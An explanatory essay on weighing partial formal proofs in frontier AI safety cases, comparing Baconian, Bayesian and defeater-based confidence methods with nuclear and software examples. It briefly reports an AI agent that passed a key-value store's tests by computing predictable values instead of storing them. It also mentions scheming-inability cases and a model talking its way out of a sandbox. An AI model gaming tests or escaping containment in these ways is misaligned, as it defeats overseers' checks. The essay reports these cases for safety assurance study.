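# How much confidence partial verification should add to a frontier AI safety case

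## What a safety case claims and what a partial proof leaves open

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to put a reactor into service. A reviewer then looks for weaknesses, and a board or regulator decides. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in 1965 and notes its later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Developers in several of these fields had previously only needed to follow set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how, after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave nobody a reason to assess the safety of the whole system. The paper also concedes that there is little empirical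 evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

Governments and AI companies have since taken an interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The evidence may include a mathematical proof. The proof will usually cover something smaller or simpler than the system people use, so it is not obvious how much it should raise confidence that the whole system is safe.

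### From evidence to a top-level claim

A safety case argues for a conclusion called its top-level claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use the top-level claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two subclaims support it. The first is that, even with its safeguards removed, the system would give no extra help in any realistic setting to attackers who use conventional methods. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel kinds of cyberattack.

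Suppose that testers set the model a series of hacking tasks and it fails them. Their report is evidence, but alone it establishes only that this model failed these tasks under these conditions. To support the subclaim about conventional attacks, the developer has to argue that the help real attackers would need is at least as hard to provide as the test tasks, and that the testers drew out everything the model could do. The developer also has to allow for later improvement. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues include a margin for a year of better prompting and surrounding software, after which the case lapses. The top-level claim follows if both subclaims hold and if conventional and novel attacks together cover every kind of attack.

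This kind of argument, that a system lacks the ability to do serious harm, is called an inability argument. A mathematical proof would serve as evidence at the bottom of the structure, as the test report does. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside expert judgement and operational data. Like a test report, a proof needs an argument to connect it to the claim above it.

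### Risk and confidence

A top-level claim can contain a probability. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people reaches one in ten million. That probability is different from the probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and past records show that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasons behind it, and it would mean the same thing if the forecast were itself a probability.

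Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose reviewers have 95% confidence in a case for the one-in-ten-million limit, and the real risk is one in a thousand per year if the argument is wrong. The overall risk could then be as high as 0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻³, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is five hundred times the stated limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can also trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. For example, it is easier to support a claim that losses above some sum are unlikely than a claim that there is no cyber risk at all.

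A stated risk level can stay the same while confidence in it falls. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026 that kept the risk from automated AI research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

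A proof makes a reviewer more confident in a subclaim, but it doesn't change the hazard unless the work of proving reveals a fault that someone then fixes.

### What formal verification establishes

Testing checks a program's results on some inputs, while formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all of them. An engineer first writes a specification, the formal statement of the property to prove, and describes the program and its surroundings in the same mathematical language. The engineer, or now often an AI model, then writes a proof, a chain of logical steps from that description to the property. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so it matters little who wrote it. A language model may "hallucinate nonsense" (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*), but the checker will reject the faulty proof and the model will have to try again.

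*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says that frontier models crossed a threshold in formal proof in late 2025, and that no checker can catch a mistake in the specification. For example, a specification for a program that sorts lists might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a checker will rightly accept the proof. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

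The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by more than a hundred participants from eleven countries, describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". How much a proof adds to a safety case depends largely on those assumptions.

### Four ways in which a proof can be partial

Partial verification is proof that covers only an abstraction, a component, some properties or some inputs of the deployed system. A single project can be partial in all four ways. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)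 describes the limits of the result.

The proofs are about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The model is an abstraction, which leaves out detail so that something can be proved, and it doesn't include physical faults such as a manufacturing defect in a chip. The proofs cover components, in this case 239 entry points, which are small programs written to feed test data into a library. They don't cover the applications that people build on those libraries. The properties proved are that the program exits normally with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could pass. The proofs cover only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.

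The number of different inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could replace the proof. How much the proof's limits matter depends on the surrounding software. If other software refuses larger files before they reach the library, the size limit hardly weakens the safety case, provided that someone has checked that the refusal works. Other software can't make up for the upside-down pictures in a similar way, and fixing them would take a new specification and a new proof.

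### When a proof about an abstraction carries over

Some abstractions lose nothing that matters for safety. For example, a payments database writes records to a drive and occasionally sends a flush, a command to move everything in the drive's temporary memory to permanent storage. An engineer wants to prove that the database never shows a half-finished payment after a power cut. When a real drive loses power, it loses some of the writes made since the last flush, and which ones it loses depends on its internal design. The engineer does not know that design, so they use a model in which any combination of unflushed writes may be lost.

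This is a sound over-approximation, an abstraction that includes every behaviour the real system can show. If the set of the real system's behaviours, B(S), lies inside the set of the abstraction's behaviours, B(A), then a proof that B(A) contains no half-finished payment also proves that B(S) contains none.

Because the model allows behaviours the real drive may not have, it can raise false alarms. If some combination of lost writes in the model produces a half-finished payment, the engineer cannot tell whether the real drive would ever lose that combination, so the database may be safe even though the proof fails. A proof about the model also carries over to the real drive only for claims about what never happens or what always happens. Proving that recovery is possible in the model does not establish that it is possible on the real drive, because the successful run may be one that the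 real drive cannot produce.

Suppose the drive reports that a flush is complete while some of the data are still in temporary memory. A power cut at that moment destroys writes that the model treats as safe. This run belongs to B(S) but not to B(A), so the proof is still valid but does not cover it. Determining whether B(S) lies inside B(A) requires evidence about the drives, from measurements, data sheets or knowledge of the firmware, which a proof about the database cannot provide.

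### The model gap and the requirement gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) generalize this problem in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. An evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts a program if it meets the written specification in a model of its environment. The model gap is the difference between that model and the real system in its real environment, and one of their examples is a drive that mishandles a flush. The requirement gap is the difference between the specification and what people need the system to do.

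Both gaps appear in a case they describe. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could compute each one when a test requested it. The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that the store must keep what its users give it. The model gap was that the benchmark's values were predictable, while real users store arbitrary ones. Closing one gap would have left the other open, because more realistic data would not have added the missing requirement.

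If the proof system and its checker are correct, a proof rules out every run admitted by the model in which the program breaks its requirements, including runs that tests could miss. This supports the claim that the program meets its requirements within the model, but the top-level claim of a safety case is about what people need in the real world. The case therefore needs further subclaims that the model covers the real conditions and that the specification captures what matters. If a reviewer assigns 90% confidence to each of these and treats them as independent, the argument supports the top-level claim with at most 81% confidence, even if the proof is flawless.

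Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed for open and changing systems. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, so no written list of requirements is complete. Models of the environment also go out of date. For example, a driver update that reduces the memory available to a program can make the program fail long after it was accepted. They argue from examples and general reasoning rather than a theorem, and their argument is weaker for a sealed device with one narrow job. It applies more strongly to a frontier model that answers millions of people on any subject.

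### How far proof reaches for frontier models

In 2025 the *Singapore Consensus* concluded that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, repeats the finding almost word for word and calls the methods "not currently common or practical for frontier AI systems".

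Part of the difficulty is the number of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that has access only to a model's outputs and must establish a property for every text up to a given length. In the worst case, it must check a number of texts proportional to the total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. A verifier that uses the network's internals can do better in principle, for instance by bounding how much a small change in the input can change the output. These bounds loosen with every layer, and forcing a model to satisfy a tight bound prevents the sharp switching of attention it needs for precise tasks. The paper proposes restricting proofs to sets of inputs with a regular structure, so those proofs would also be partial.

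The libraries that Claude verified in October 2026 do not change this, because they are conventional software. AI models have become good at writing proofs about programs, but a frontier model is a network of learned numbers for which nobody has a full specification. The proofs within reach are about what surrounds the model. Both editions of the *Singapore Consensus* mention code written by AI, scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) and containment measures. A proof that a sandbox has no memory errors could support one subclaim in a safety case, but it would not rule out the model persuading an employee to let it out.

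No developer appears to have published a safety case that rests on a proof about the model itself. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence as tests on proxy tasks, findings from the literature and the company's threat analysis. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview draws on experience with earlier models, monitoring of training and measurements of relevant capabilities.

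A partial proof would therefore join a body of mostly empirical evidence, and assessors have three main methods for judging how much confidence the whole deserves. In the Baconian method, an assessor lists the ways a claim could be false and counts how many the evidence has ruled out. In the Bayesian method, the assessor starts with a probability that the claim is true and revises it according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the defeater-based method, of which Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is the most developed version, reviewers look for reasons to doubt each part of the argument, and the developer must either answer each doubt or knowingly accept it as a risk.

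## Counting the doubts that have been ruled out: the Baconian method

The Baconian method uses eliminative induction, which means supporting a claim by ruling out, one by one, the ways it could be false. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began applying the method to safety cases in 2012. Its researchers took the idea from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who had developed it from the work of Francis Bacon.

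### From Bacon's tables to Cohen's grades

In 1620 Bacon objected to induction that only collects favourable cases. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) describes the procedure he wanted instead. Someone investigating heat would list things that are hot, such as the sun's rays, then similar things that are not hot, then things whose heat varies. They would discard every explanation that conflicts with the lists and accept what remains only "after a sufficient number of negatives". Bacon meant to define degrees of certainty for such conclusions but never did.

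Cohen added grades of support to the Baconian method in the 1970s. One of his examples is Karl von Frisch's study of whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on a piece of blue cardboard and watched whether the bees came back to it. They might have been following a smell or a shape, so he varied those too. In Cohen's account, researchers in each field know from experience which circumstances tend to overturn a given kind of generalization, and they rank these circumstances from the greatest threat to the least. Each test varies all the circumstances from the previous test plus the next one in the ranking. A generalization that passes the first i of n tests has the grade i|n.

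Passing a more demanding test raises the grade, but watching another thousand bees under the same conditions can't, because it rules out no new explanation. A generalization with grade 3|n has passed every test that one with grade 2|n passed and one more, so it always has better support. The grades don't measure how much better, because they are ranks, like finishing places in a race, and can't meaningfully be added. Middling grades in different fields can't be compared either, since the lists of tests differ.

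### Cohen's rules for "and" and "not"

*The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) applies these grades to legal proof. In its best-known example, 1,000 people are in the seats at a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can testify about any one spectator. The organizers sue one man in the crowd for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, so a court that decided civil cases on the balance of probability would find against him. It would also have to find against everyone else, and the organizers could collect 1,000 admission fees even though 499 people had already paid.

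Cohen blamed the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add to one. Under this rule, the two parties divide a fixed amount of merit between them, even when neither has evidence about this particular man. In Cohen's system, both "he paid" and "he did not pay" have grade zero. Levi (2008), in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, sets out the system's rules, which differ from those of ordinary probability as follows.

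| | Ordinary probability | Cohen's grades |
|---|---|---|
| H and K are both true | P(H) × P(K given H) | the lower of the two grades |
| H and its negation | the two add up to 1 | if one is above 0, the other is 0; both can be 0 |

The rule for "and" matters a lot for safety cases because they join many subclaims. If a case needs twenty independent subclaims, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Under the Baconian rule, if each subclaim had the grade 4|5 on a common scale, their conjunction would also have the grade 4|5. A long argument therefore doesn't lose support merely by being long. But twenty subclaims offer more chances for error than one, and a reviewer who sees only the lowest grade will miss this.

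Cohen's rules also avoid the lottery paradox. In a fair draw with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Anyone who accepts every claim that probable must accept that each ticket will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win. On Cohen's scale, as Levi explains, "this ticket will lose" and "this ticket will win" both have grade zero, so it is sensible to suspend judgement.

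### The doubts about a four-block program

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) turned Cohen's tests into doubts about an argument, which they call defeaters. They distinguish three kinds, using the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater would make the claim false, for example if Harry has renounced his citizenship. An undermining defeater would make the evidence false, for example if he was born in London, though he may still be British. An undercutting defeater would break the link between the evidence and the claim. If Harry's parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, his birth there does not make him a citizen, but he could have become one in some other way.

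The assessor lists n doubts, called defeaters, eliminates i of them with evidence or argument, and reports the grade i|n, read as "i out of n". This grade can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts open and 1|2 leaves one.

Their worked example is a small program with four basic blocks, which are stretches of code with one entrance and one exit. An "egregious" error is one that makes the program fail every time the faulty code runs. A tester runs the program once, and it passes through blocks 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds. How confident should the tester be that no block contains an egregious error?

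There are four rebutting defeaters, one for each block, and a single successful run of a block eliminates the doubt about it. The test ran three blocks successfully, so the grade is 3|4. The undercutting defeater is that the inference from "every block has succeeded at least once" to "no block has an egregious error" might have exceptions. The definition of egregious rules out exceptions, so the grade is 1|1. The three undermining defeaters are that whatever judged the test a success may have been wrong, the results may belong to a different version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be inaccurate. The tester has no evidence on any of these, so the grade is 0|3.

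Together the eight doubts give a grade of 4|8. The assessor can add the numbers here only because no doubt appears twice; a doubt shared by two parts of an argument counts once. Inferring "the program has no such error" from "no identified block has such an error" adds another doubt, that someone overlooked a block. With that doubt still open, the grade for the whole program would be 4|9.

Goodenough and colleagues compare this with a calculation of probability. If one block in a thousand contains an egregious error, the chance that all four are free of them is 0.999⁴, or 0.996, before testing. Once testing has cleared three of the blocks, it is 0.999. The probability hardly changes, but the grade for the rebutting doubts goes from 0|4 to 3|4, which they find more informative. The small change in probability is still correct if the error rate is known. The grade deserves more attention when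 the error rate is unknown, as it is for most ways a frontier model could cause harm.

A year later the same researchers changed which doubts they count. In Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* (2013), the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review and logs of user errors. The diagram contains eight doubts, but two are general doubts broken down into more specific ones, so the researchers count only the six at the ends of the branches. Four of these have been ruled out, which gives a grade of 4|6. The remaining two are that the people in the trial were not typical users and that they did not use the keypad in typical conditions.

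### Where a partial proof fits

In *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, Goodenough and Weinstock (2015) apply the scheme to a proof about a model. The claim is that nobody can start an engine without first proving their identity. The obvious doubt is that a defect in the authentication protocol could let an intruder through. The engineers model the protocol as a state machine, a diagram of the states a system can be in and the moves between them, and prove that an unauthenticated user can never reach the state "start engine".

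The proof removes the doubt about the protocol but introduces three others: the proof may contain a bug, the model may not be faithful to the engine, or the theorem may not express what "authenticated" is supposed to mean. The doubt about the model is the model gap, and it has three parts. The states and moves may not match the protocol's design, the conditions for moving between states may not match how the engine really works, or the model may be so badly built that even trivial facts about it can't be proved. A tool that derives the model from the actual code helps with the match to the design. Checking that every state in the diagram is reachable also helps, because if an error in the diagram made "start engine" unreachable for everyone, the theorem would be true but worthless.

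The proof's effect on the grade depends on which version of the method the assessor uses. Before the proof there is one open doubt, so the grade is 0|1. Under the 2012 rules the proof eliminates that doubt and adds three, which gives 1|4. Under the 2013 rules the three specific doubts replace the general one, and the grade becomes 0|3. There is a case for leaving the numerator at zero even though the proof is flawless, because the proof gives little reason to trust the engine until someone has compared the model with the engine. The engineers have gained a better set of questions, since they began by asking whether there was a flaw anywhere in the protocol and now have three narrower things to check.

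A modern proof checker removes most of the doubt about bugs in the proof, which brings the grade to 1|3. Running a second checker on the same theorem would not raise the grade, because the remaining doubts concern the model and the theorem.

Goodenough and Weinstock also use a triangle to show how much an imperfect model can reduce confidence in a proven conclusion. If two sides are 3 and 4 units long and the angle between them is a right angle, Pythagoras's theorem proves that the third side is exactly 5. The claim is that a physical triangle's third side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. The measured sides are accurate to 0.02 and the angle to one degree, each with 99% confidence. With those tolerances, the third side is within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66%. Most of the error comes from the angle, so measuring it more accurately would raise confidence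 in the claim more than any further work on the proof. Goodenough and Weinstock say they were fortunate to have a formula that turns errors in the model into errors in the conclusion. Nobody has such a formula for a proof about the software around a frontier model.

If a proof covers only some properties, doubts about the others remain. Goodenough (2015) makes this point in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* about static analysis, in which a tool searches code for errors without running it. The tool may miss errors, and engineers may misuse it or forget to give it some of the code. Even a perfect result would not rule out mistakes in timing, design, specification or requirements. Similarly, Claude's proofs that 123 software libraries don't crash leave open every doubt about the libraries' output.

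### Objections to counting, and the replies

The count treats all doubts as equal. Graydon imagines a claim that some software meets a safety requirement, with test results as the evidence. One doubt is that the testers ran the wrong version, and another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while someone was typing it up. Eliminating either doubt gives 1|2, although few reviewers would worry about the memory errors. Goodenough and colleagues conceded in 2012 that the number should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, and said they were working on it. They later answered, in a passage Graydon quotes, that developers wouldn't list trivial doubts to take credit for eliminating them, just as they wouldn't pad a safety case with negligible hazards.

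That is a lot to ask of a company that wants to deploy its product. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks developers to record the reason for each doubt and how severe it is. Severity also depends on the rest of the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an AI safety case with a table of defeaters. Many of them would be fatal to a case that relied only on the system's inability to do harm, but they matter less in this one because it relies mainly on oversight and other controls. A count would give each defeater the same weight in both kinds of case.

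Graydon traces the problem to a change in what the numbers mean. Cohen ordered his tests so that each one included those before it, and a higher rank always meant better support. The Software Engineering Institute kept his notation but dropped the ordering, so its grade is only a count of doubts eliminated. A case with three out of four doubts eliminated can now be weaker than a case with two out of four. Graydon found no empirical evidence that the count was valid and recommended giving it a different name. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) still uses the old name, listing Baconian probabilities among the numerical methods for assessing confidence.

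For proofs, it might be possible to restore the order of the doubts. Goodenough observes that evidence of the same type shares the same doubts about its validity, and he counts proofs as a type. Suppose assessors agreed to ask first whether the model is faithful, then whether the theorem is right, and then whether the prover is sound, and to stop at the first open doubt. A developer who had checked only the model would have rank 1. One who had checked the theorem and the prover but not the model would have rank 0, although a plain count would put the second developer ahead, 2|3 to 1|3. People would still have to agree on the order, and the ranks could be used only to compare proofs with each other.

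Another objection is that n depends on how finely the assessor divides the doubts. The four-block program has only two paths from start to finish, and the test followed one of them. If the assessor lists one doubt per path instead of one per block, the grade for the same test changes from 3|4 to 1|2. Goodenough and colleagues raised this problem themselves and replied that nobody should compare grades from different arguments, and that one doubt remains in either case. In 2013 they added that the denominator is "not so interesting" and that the number of doubts still open is what matters.

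The reply works for the program but not for the engine. Suppose the engineers have ruled out the doubts about the proof and the theorem, leaving only the doubt about the model. The grade is 2|3. If they split the remaining doubt into its three parts, the grade becomes 2|5, with three doubts open, though nobody has learned anything about the engine. The number of open doubts depends on the wording as much as the total does, so a reviewer has to read the open doubts themselves.

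Finding a new doubt also lowers the grade. A team that has eliminated all four of its doubts has a grade of 4|4. If it keeps looking and finds a fifth, it drops to 4|5, while a team that stopped looking stays at 4|4. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that people new to the method find it "disturbing" that someone can always add another doubt. They answer that any safety case may need revising when new information turns up, and that their method only makes this visible. This is true, but teams still have an incentive to stop looking.

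Duan and colleagues, whose proposal Graydon reviews, tried to reward developers for searching for doubts. They turn the numbers of eliminated and remaining doubts into a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as the numbers grow. The grades 4|5 and 8|10 both give an average of 0.8, but the curve for 8|10 is narrower and so earns more confidence. Unfortunately, a developer could get the same reward by splitting every doubt in two.

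Doubts that nobody has listed don't count. The diagram for the engine has no entry for a thief who bypasses the protocol and wires the starter motor directly. Eliminating every listed doubt would give the claim what Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence, even though the thief could still drive away. They reply that no hazard analysis finds every hazard either, and that the best anyone can do is list as many doubts as practicable. An assessor can also list the incompleteness as a doubt. The keypad diagram, for example, has an entry for the possibility that the designers failed to identify some relevant error. But such an entry counts as one doubt however much is missing, and a great deal may be missing for a frontier model, because nobody can write a full list of its requirements.

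### What a decision-maker can learn from the grade

A board that hears "95% confidence" learns how likely the claim is to be true, but not which doubts account for the other 5%. A grade of 4|6 comes with a list of the two doubts that remain. For the keypad, the board could then order a new trial with typical users in a typical ward. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, and doesn't mean that the case will fail.

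The grade also separates a lack of evidence from mixed evidence. Suppose nobody has compared the state machine with the engine. An assessor asked for the probability that the two match might say 0.5, and might say the same after a thorough study with mixed results. On the Baconian scale, the unexamined model has grade zero, which distinguishes it from a model that has been studied.

Regulators often need a number for the risk itself, such as a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of catastrophe. Goodenough and colleagues suggest putting that number into the claim and then grading the claim. Graydon reproduces a later example of theirs, in which the claim is that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, with 99% statistical certainty. The doubt is that a failure might occur in 4,603 random tests. A system that failed once in a thousand uses would have only a 1% chance of passing them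 all (0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01), so 4,603 successes eliminate the doubt. Another 4,603 would not raise the grade, but they would support a claim of half the failure rate.

The grade is much less help in deciding whether to deploy. A company with a grade of 4|6 may have to choose between deploying now and spending three months on a fifth doubt. To choose, it needs to know how much safer the extra work would make the decision. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, point out that the method doesn't define how much confidence rises when a doubt is ruled out, and researchers disagree about whether it should rise at all or only return to its level before anyone raised the doubt. The company would have to judge how likely the fifth doubt is to be true and how much harm would follow if it were.

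## Turning a proof into a probability: Bayesian arguments

The Bayesian method adds the number missing from a Baconian grade, a probability that the claim is true. An assessor starts with a prior probability and revises it using the evidence to get a posterior probability. Both measure how strongly the assessor believes the claim, so two assessors with the same evidence can reach different figures.

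### How far a proof moves the odds

The rule for revising is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a proof about a system, the likelihood ratio is:

P(the proof succeeds, if the system is safe) ÷ P(the proof succeeds, if the system is unsafe)

A proof can succeed for an unsafe system if the danger lies in the model gap, in the requirement gap, or in a property that nobody tried to prove. The second probability is therefore above zero, and a single proof can't make it certain that the system is safe.

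Suppose an assessor thinks that a share c of the probability that the system is unsafe comes from faults the proof would catch. The proof can't succeed if one of those faults is present. Suppose also that if the danger lies elsewhere, the proof succeeds as often as it would for a safe system. The likelihood ratio is then 1/(1 − c). It doesn't depend on how often engineers manage to prove safe systems safe, because that figure cancels out. The table shows how much a successful proof raises the confidence of an assessor who started at 90%.

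| Share of the danger the proof would catch | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 91% |
| 50% | 2 | 95% |
| 90% | 10 | 99% |
| 99% | 100 | 99.9% |

For the engine that should start only for someone who has proved their identity, c depends on how thieves work. If nine out of ten would wire the starter motor directly, even a flawless proof about the authentication protocol belongs in the first row. A second proof of the same theorem about the same model has a ratio of 1, because the first already rules out every fault the second could catch.

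In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to check that a piece of evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. They use the posterior probability to measure confidence in the claim.

### When doubt about the argument swamps the proved figure

A regulator usually wants to know how likely the system is to fail. For a reactor's protection system, that means the probability of failure on the next demand, which is the next time the system has to act. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the highest this probability can be when an expert will state only that they are 1 − x sure the failure probability is at most y.

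Many sets of beliefs fit that statement. In the worst of them, the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Suppose a proof supports a failure probability of one in a million, and the expert has 5% doubt about whether the proof applies to the real system. With x = 0.05 and y = 0.000001, the bound is 0.05000095, or about one in twenty, which is some 50,000 times the proved figure. A better proof that lowered y to one in a billion would reduce the bound by about 0.002%, while halving the doubt would nearly halve the bound.

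The bound is symmetric in x and y, so neither can be larger than the risk the expert wants to claim. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a system that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. An expert who leaves a margin by arguing for a failure rate below one in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that lower rate. If the requirement were one in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

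The bound in the example assumes that the system always fails if the expert is wrong, which may seem harsh. If the expert could show that the proved figure is wrong by at most a factor of 100, the bound would drop from 0.05 to about six in a million. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option and call it harder to defend. It is especially hard to defend when the proof is about a model, because the proof sets no limit on failures outside the model, such as a thief wiring the starter motor and starting the engine every time.

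Doubt can dominate the result even without the worst-case assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function in a case study from a European nuclear research project. The experts heard a presentation, requested further information and discussed their judgements. Three of them gave the system a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident that the failure probability was below one in a hundred, but the average over their beliefs was about one in a hundred because the small chance of a much worse system pulled it up.

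### What tests add to a doubtful proof

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how regulators met this problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, and extensive testing later supported the figure.

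At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that the experts were fairly confident of a failure rate of one in 10,000, so one in 1,000 was safe enough to treat as true. Bishop and colleagues asked whether such reasoning can ever be justified. They conclude that a bound based on prior belief alone is too conservative to be useful. Successful tests improve the bound quickly, because a system that always fails would have failed the first one. After some successes, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails rarely enough to have passed so far, but often enough to matter.

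A proof can also give an expert grounds to believe that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who reasons that, because a system and its design are simple and engineers have formally verified parts of it, there is a chance "they got it completely right". They think experts would find that chance easier to judge than whether a complex, faulty system has an extremely small failure probability.

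The next table gives some of their results. In every column the expert begins with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. The columns differ in how much of that 95% is belief that the system has no faults.

| Tests passed without failure | No stated belief in fault-freeness | 50% belief | 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0505 | 0.0502 | 0.0500 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |
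| 100 | 0.00069 | 0.00042 | 0.00021 |
| 1,000 | 0.00052 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 |

Belief in fault-freeness makes almost no difference before testing, but after 1,000 tests it lowers the bound by a factor of nearly 20. In the first column, the bound cannot fall below 0.0005 however many tests the system passes, because the expert has said nothing about how likely smaller values are.

Under the same formula, about 19,000 tests without failure lower the bound for the proof with 5% doubt from one in twenty to about two in a million. An assessor who had no proof and began by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would need about half a million such tests to reach that figure. The proof therefore saves a lot of testing, even though it barely lowers the bound by itself.

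These results require tests that represent real use and a method of judging their outcomes that is never wrong. Both conditions are hard to meet for a frontier model, because attackers search for inputs that random tests would almost never include, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.

Belief in fault-freeness matters more the longer a system has to run. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write P for confidence that a system is fault-free and q for its failure probability if it does have a fault. The probability that it survives n demands is:

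P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ⁿ

A system known to fail once in a million demands has less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving ten million. If an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no faults, its chance of surviving any number of demands is at least 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to explain how regulators can reasonably certify an aircraft type after far fewer test flights than it will make in service. The initial confidence only has to cover the first few months, when the fleet is small. If those months pass without failure, that is evidence that the aircraft will be safe over the next few, when the fleet is larger. A developer that replaces its frontier model every few months has little time to build up a record like this.

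### A second channel that may be perfect

Sizewell B had two protection systems, called channels, and either could shut down the reactor. If each channel failed once in a thousand demands, both would fail together once in a million only if their failures were independent. Experiments with separately written programs show that their failures are not independent, because some demands are harder than others and tend to make both programs fail.

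Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. The main channel at Sizewell B ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. The backup was hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor could ask how likely it was to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

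Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p be the probability that A fails on a demand, and r the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, which can't happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Imperfection is a permanent feature of B, unconnected with any particular demand. If p is already known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail this time. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

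P(the system fails on a demand) ≤ p × r

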